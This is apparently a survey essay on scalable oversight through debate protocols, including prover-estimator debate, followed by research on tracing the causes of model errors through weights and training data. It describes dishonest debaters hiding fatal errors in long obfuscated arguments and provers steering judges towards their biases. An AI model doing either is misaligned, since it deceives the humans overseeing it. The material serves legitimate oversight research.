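*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large pull request. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The pull request's author traces through the function, and the critic disputes a single library call. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number.

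*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in experiments with human and model judges, debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites theoretical support for debate, a proof by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

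That proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always tell which sub-claim was false. In refereed delegation, the honest company can tell because it has run the same program and has its own result for every intermediate step. A critic of an argument may have no such results to compare against. It may know that the conclusion is false for an unrelated reason, which doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

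### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

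In an *obfuscated argument* of this kind, the honest debater can only say that one of the steps must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, which may also be long and depend on every step. A judge who checks a few steps will find that they are all correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Such arguments are easy to construct. Someone defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. Splitting both assertions in a similar way, with new statements, gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

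### A number that is certainly not prime

Suppose one debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 89.7. The debater therefore makes four sub-claims:

- 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 23
- 8,051 has no factor from 24 to 45
- 8,051 has no factor from 46 to 67
- 8,051 has no factor from 68 to 89

The critic can refute the main claim without looking for a factor. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so the number is not prime and at least one sub-claim is false. The remainder doesn't show which one, so the critic has to find a factor. That is easy here. Since 8,051 = 83 × 97, the last sub-claim is the false one.

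For a 617-digit product of two large primes, a computer can still run a reliable test of this general kind quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. The debate would not be long, because about 1,024 halvings would reduce the range of possible factors to a single number, but the critic doesn't know which half to choose. If it guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

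Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the critic could explain to the judge that finding factors is far harder than testing whether a number is prime. The critic had no similar clue to point to in their physics arguments.

### Estimating instead of pointing

One way to avoid obfuscation is to stop splitting claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) describes protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent. The drawback, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, is that the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For a pull request, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

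*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in June 2025, still splits the argument into sub-claims but no longer requires the critic to name the false one. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
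2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol randomly draws a set of true-or-false answers from these probabilities and works out whether they make the current claim true.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
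6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it directly.

In each round, let p be the estimate for the current claim, and let m be 1 if the drawn answers (or, in the last round, the person's judgement) make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Let a be +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it accepted it. The prover receives

a × (m − p)

multiplied by the round's stakes, and the estimator loses the same amount.

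Suppose that neither system can factor 8,051. The estimator gives the claim that it is prime a probability of 0, and says that exactly one of the four sub-claims is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Each sub-claim then has a 75 percent probability of being true. Any set of answers drawn from these probabilities contains one false sub-claim, which is consistent with the estimate of 0. The prover chooses a sub-claim and calls 75 percent too low. If this is the last round, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of

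0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The prover earns nothing from its obfuscation, even though the estimator never found the false claim. The prover also misses a small opening payment, which depends on whether its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability. It would have received this payment if it had answered that 8,051 is not prime.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Let d be the depth of the debate and ρ a number, explained below, that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim has a strategy that earns, on average, at least

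1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however powerful, provided that its argument is stable enough. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average earnings to at most

P(correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where P(correct) is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover that always lies earns at most η. The second half holds even when the argument is unstable and neither system can solve the sub-claims.

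An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in at least a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4 percent, even if the studies tend to fail together.

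A 100-step proof in which every step must hold has a ρ of 100. An estimator can give each step a 1% chance of being the only wrong one. If the proof is correct, each estimate is off by only 1 percentage point, yet together they imply that the proof fails. An honest estimator might give the same estimates for a proof with one hidden error. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both by design.

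Stability is a matter of degree, because any argument with q sub-claims is at least q-stable. The degree affects how much training is needed, since the number of debates before the prover gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d. At depth d = 5, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if ρ is 100. The second figure is no better than choosing at random among 100 sub-claims each time.

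The estimator's work can also be large. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four sub-claims and nearly 17 million for eight. The theorem therefore assumes that each round has only a few sub-claims, so an argument can't become stable by citing hundreds of studies at once.

These results come from the July 2026 version of the paper. The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones). Three new co-authors found the error and corrected the definition.

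### Objections and replies

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the method, Barnes said she was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the original difficulty was distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is safe, but it also rejects honest ones. Irving agreed.

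She suggested looking for a protocol that tests whether the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. Mathematicians can quickly check any lemma in the proof that a primality test works, so their failure to find a flaw is good evidence that the proof is sound. But failing to find a factor in a huge range of numbers is very weak evidence that there is none, because nobody can quickly check whether the range contains one.

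Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the example, a prover that knew the factor could always choose a true sub-claim and gain 0.25. Irving replied that the theorem assumes two systems with similar abilities and knowledge. Using copies of one model and letting the estimator read the prover's reasoning might come close to meeting this assumption, but he did not expect the guarantee to hold against a much stronger prover.

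Charlie Steiner suggested that the human judge might be systematically biased, for example by tending to find unpleasant claims improbable. The prover writes the sub-claims, so it could steer the debate towards ones that exploit the bias. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the outcome unsafe even if the debate worked as intended, though he thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias.

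### Attempts to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote of several checks decided the final claims.

The models did not learn to play the game. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it had access to the passage.

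Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can achieve, but stress that they have not refuted the protocol. Even the structural diagnosis goes beyond their evidence. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so the smallest model's prover was updated at most 20 times and hardly changed. The debates were also shallow, and no test contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment shows that small models struggle with the basic skills the protocol needs, but it does not test whether a trained estimator can resist obfuscation.

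Larger experiments will also need to account for obfuscation. Irving said in his exchange with Barnes that studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges and a demanding standard, such as very reliably reaching the right answer, rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

### Doing without a second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* questions whether a debate between two systems is the right starting point, because the systems must have equal abilities and a proper incentive to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful. If both prefer the same wrong answer, neither challenges it. The paper instead looks for *interactive proofs*, in which a person questions a single untrusted system in a way that exposes false claims.

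Most such proofs rely on the mathematical structure of the computation, and a person's judgement has no known structure of that kind. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports that Chen, Kalai and Xi have built protocols for certain classes of computation that consult an outside source, such as a human expert. It also cites proofs that no efficient protocol can work for all such computations, even if the dishonest system has only limited computing power.

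## Causes spread through the model itself

The wrong symbol in the circular shift has an exact position in the output, but its cause may not have an exact position in the model. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a research group's account of its work, contrasts a conventional program, which fails at a line that a developer can point to, with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from many weights (its adjustable numbers) acting together.

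Suppose again that the model gave `>=` a probability of 0.55 and `>` a probability of 0.40. One could blame the random draw that picked `>=`, the weights that made it more likely than `>`, or the training documents that shaped those weights.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Most research on locating causes in the weights concerns simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. *Causal tracing*, a method from 2022, looks for the layers that carry such a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

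1. Run the model normally and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the saved activations for one token at a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

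(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.5, their effect is 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54.

The researchers who developed causal tracing used it to choose where to apply ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace them with false ones at various layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

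These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for erasing or strengthening a fact, where tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "[m]any layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Tracing results can still be correct, because where information travels during a run is a different question from where an intervention can change the answer.

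More recent work has made the locations look less exact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose where to edit, but selects seven neighbouring layers and cautions that their weights do not store facts in isolation. *SCAN* (2026) looks for smaller components instead of whole layers, and reports better results than other editors on almost every measure after 1,000 successive edits.

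However, changing a behaviour by editing part of a model is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads improved the model's answers much more than the same kind of edit to 16 random heads. But when they trained the best edit they could for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five, none of which had stood out in the probes, that worked as well as training across the whole model.

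### Repairing code by changing one neuron

*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) applies editing to errors in code. Its method, MINT, corrects one wrong token at a time and needs the correct token as input. It scores each neuron by how much it contributed to the wrong token. For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, it then simulates a patch that pushes the model's activations away from the wrong token and towards the correct one. It applies the patch that helps most and repeats the process until the correct token becomes the most likely, patching at most five neurons.

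MINT changed an average of one neuron for each token it corrected. On short Python tasks, it raised the share of correct tokens from 81.0 to 93.5 percent for StarCoder2-3B, an open code model. This gain was measured on the same tasks that MINT had repaired, so it shows that small repairs are possible, but not that the model became a better programmer. Some patches also worked on differently worded prompts. For example, after a patch replaced a call to a nonexistent function, `distance.manhattan()`, with the correct `distance.cityblock()`, the model also used the correct name when the prompt was reworded.

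Gu and colleagues distinguish the neurons that cause a failure from those that can be changed to fix it, and they patch the second group. In program repair, by contrast, they say the line that causes a failure is also the line to change. The two repairs of the circular shift show that this isn't always true.

Another test replaced MINT's scores with random numbers, so that MINT chose from ten random neurons. This version also consistently corrected the wrong token, but its patches hardly affected anything else. On related prompts, MINT's patches raised StarCoder2-3B's accuracy by 47.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the random version. The choice of neuron evidently affects how widely a repair applies, but not whether it fixes the original case.

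Even the wider effect doesn't prove that MINT found the cause. In the benchmark's comparison examples, the model writes `>=` when the right answer is always a different operator, such as `<=`. The unrelated examples test other kinds of token. A patch that simply stopped the model from writing `>=` could therefore do well on both sets, although it would break code where `>=` was correct.

A small repair can also correct an error whose cause is spread across many components. Suppose 200 components each add 0.01 to the score of `>=` relative to `>`, so `>=` leads by 2. If a patch makes one of them contribute −2.5 instead, the total becomes −0.51 and the model writes `>`. That component supplied only half a percent of the original lead, and patching any of the other 199 would have worked equally well.

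### Responsibility in the training data

A natural way to measure a training document's responsibility is to remove it and train the model again. Let L(x; S) be the model's loss on an output x after training on a set of documents S. The loss is lower when the model considers the output more likely. The *leave-one-out effect* of a document z is

δ(z) = L(x; S without z) − L(x; S)

A positive value means the document made the output more likely. To trace the error in the circular shift, one would set x to the faulty line.

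This takes far too much computation for a large model. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to test 50 examples on GPT2-small, because it trained with and without each example from 50 random starting conditions. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) explains that the simplest estimate compares the gradients for two texts, which show how training on each would change the weights. If training on z would change the weights in much the same way as training on x, z gets a high score. A full *influence function* also accounts for the curvature of the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another approach, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression to find how much each document contributes.

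Estimated influence is very uneven across training examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found a heavy tail, with some sequences having far more influence than most. *STRIDE* (2026) reports that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of examples across several datasets. In a large dataset, that fraction can still be a lot of text. If 0.01 percent of a billion documents were responsible for an error, that would be 100,000 documents.

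Influential training documents need not contain the output. The 2023 study gave models a binary search program with uninformative variable names. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential text mainly repeated the letters A, B and C. For one with 52 billion, a binary search written in Java was among the most influential texts. If larger models draw on what texts have in common, it may be harder to trace an error to any one source. Over 50 queries, the influence of the top 500 sequences was also spread almost evenly among the larger model's lower, middle and upper layers, although individual queries had distinctive patterns.

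Leave-one-out effects can miss a cause that many documents share. If 1,000 tutorials contain the same mistake, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might prevent the error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution on invented facts, for which the source documents were known, and found that redundant documents made it less accurate.

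The estimates can also be unstable. *Small edits, large models* (2026) notes that one method's scores depend on the order of the documents during training, and that its built-in validation may not reveal the resulting noise. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture. It is still an open question how widely responsibility for a faulty line of code is spread.

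### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sampling can make a model fail differently each time it attempts a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate this variation from consistent error:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its average answer is right.

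Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions as well as SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software. For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half, accuracy was similar but the longer half was substantially more incoherent. Length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model whose reasoning goes wrong may also write more.

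Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, but that trend was noisy. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same science question made the variance inversely proportional to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if the training objective is wrong, but they don't think this was a significant problem in their tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so not all of the variance came from sampling. High variance also doesn't rule out the weights as a cause, because the weights determine how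 likely each wrong answer is.

### A hundred failed reruns

Suppose two models each write the same ten-line function 100 times, and every version has exactly one wrong line. The first model always gets line 3 wrong. The second model's errors are spread evenly, with each line wrong in ten versions.

To calculate bias and variance, we record each version as ten numbers, with 1 for the wrong line and 0 for the others. A correct version would be all zeros, so every version has a squared error of 1. The first model's average has a 1 at line 3, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. The second model's average is 0.1 at every line, so its squared bias is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and its variance is 0.9.

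| | Always line 3 | Scattered lines |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that fail | 100 | 100 |
| Squared bias, by line | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance, by line | 0 | 0.9 |
| Error-incoherence, by line | 0% | 90% |
| Error-incoherence, by pass or fail | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the result depends on what one measures. If a test records only whether the function works, both models fail every time, so both errors are pure bias.

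The first model makes the same error every time, so the error isn't an unlucky draw, and comparing samples won't reveal it. The cause still may not be compact, because the 200 components in the earlier example could produce `>=` every time, and so could an ambiguous prompt. The cause may also act before the model reaches line 3. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that many mistakes by models trained on synthetic mathematics problems were systematic, and that probes could detect some of them before the first step of the solution.

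For the second model, each line is right in 90 of the 100 versions, so combining the most common version of each line would give a correct function if the lines fit together. Yet it would be odd for all 100 versions to fail by chance, because if each line had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, about 35 versions would be correct. The failures probably have something in common, such as a requirement that the model can meet in most places but never throughout the function.

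Real errors can fall between these extremes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models on following paths through pictures and reporting a sequence of eight colours. When two runs on the same picture both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. Agreement by chance would be far rarer, because there are so many possible sequences.

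### Compact causes and compact repairs

The best evidence that causes can be compact comes from *circuits*, small parts of a model that perform a particular task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In these models, circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss, and disabling a circuit severely impaired performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights could be explained one by one, so a developer might be able to trace an error in such a model to a short list of weights. But the same paper found that this was not true of the weights in ordinary models, which most people use, and a single weight can take part in many circuits.

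Changing a few components can still fix a failure in an ordinary model. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on closing the right number of brackets in a line of Python. GPT-2 XL never succeeded when the line needed three or four closing brackets. Amplifying ten of its 1,200 attention heads raised its accuracy to almost 100 percent. The model already had components that could do the task, so it needed no new knowledge.

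However, those ten heads did not cause the errors. Rai and colleagues found that the models relied on many components, most of which promoted wrong tokens along with the right one, and that errors occurred when these unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their simple artificial prompts may have exaggerated the benefits, but the experiment clearly shows that changing a few components can repair an error that many components cause.

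In ordinary models, a departure's cause seems more likely to be spread through the model than confined to one place, because different edits often produce the same correction. The evidence is still narrow. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns stored facts, and that other kinds of learning may follow different patterns. The same could be true of errors such as misreading "greater than" in a prompt.

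An error in a single word can come from the model's design rather than from faulty weights, in which case no setting of the weights would prevent it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. If the right word depends on a word further back, a trigram model can't take that word into account, however well it is trained.
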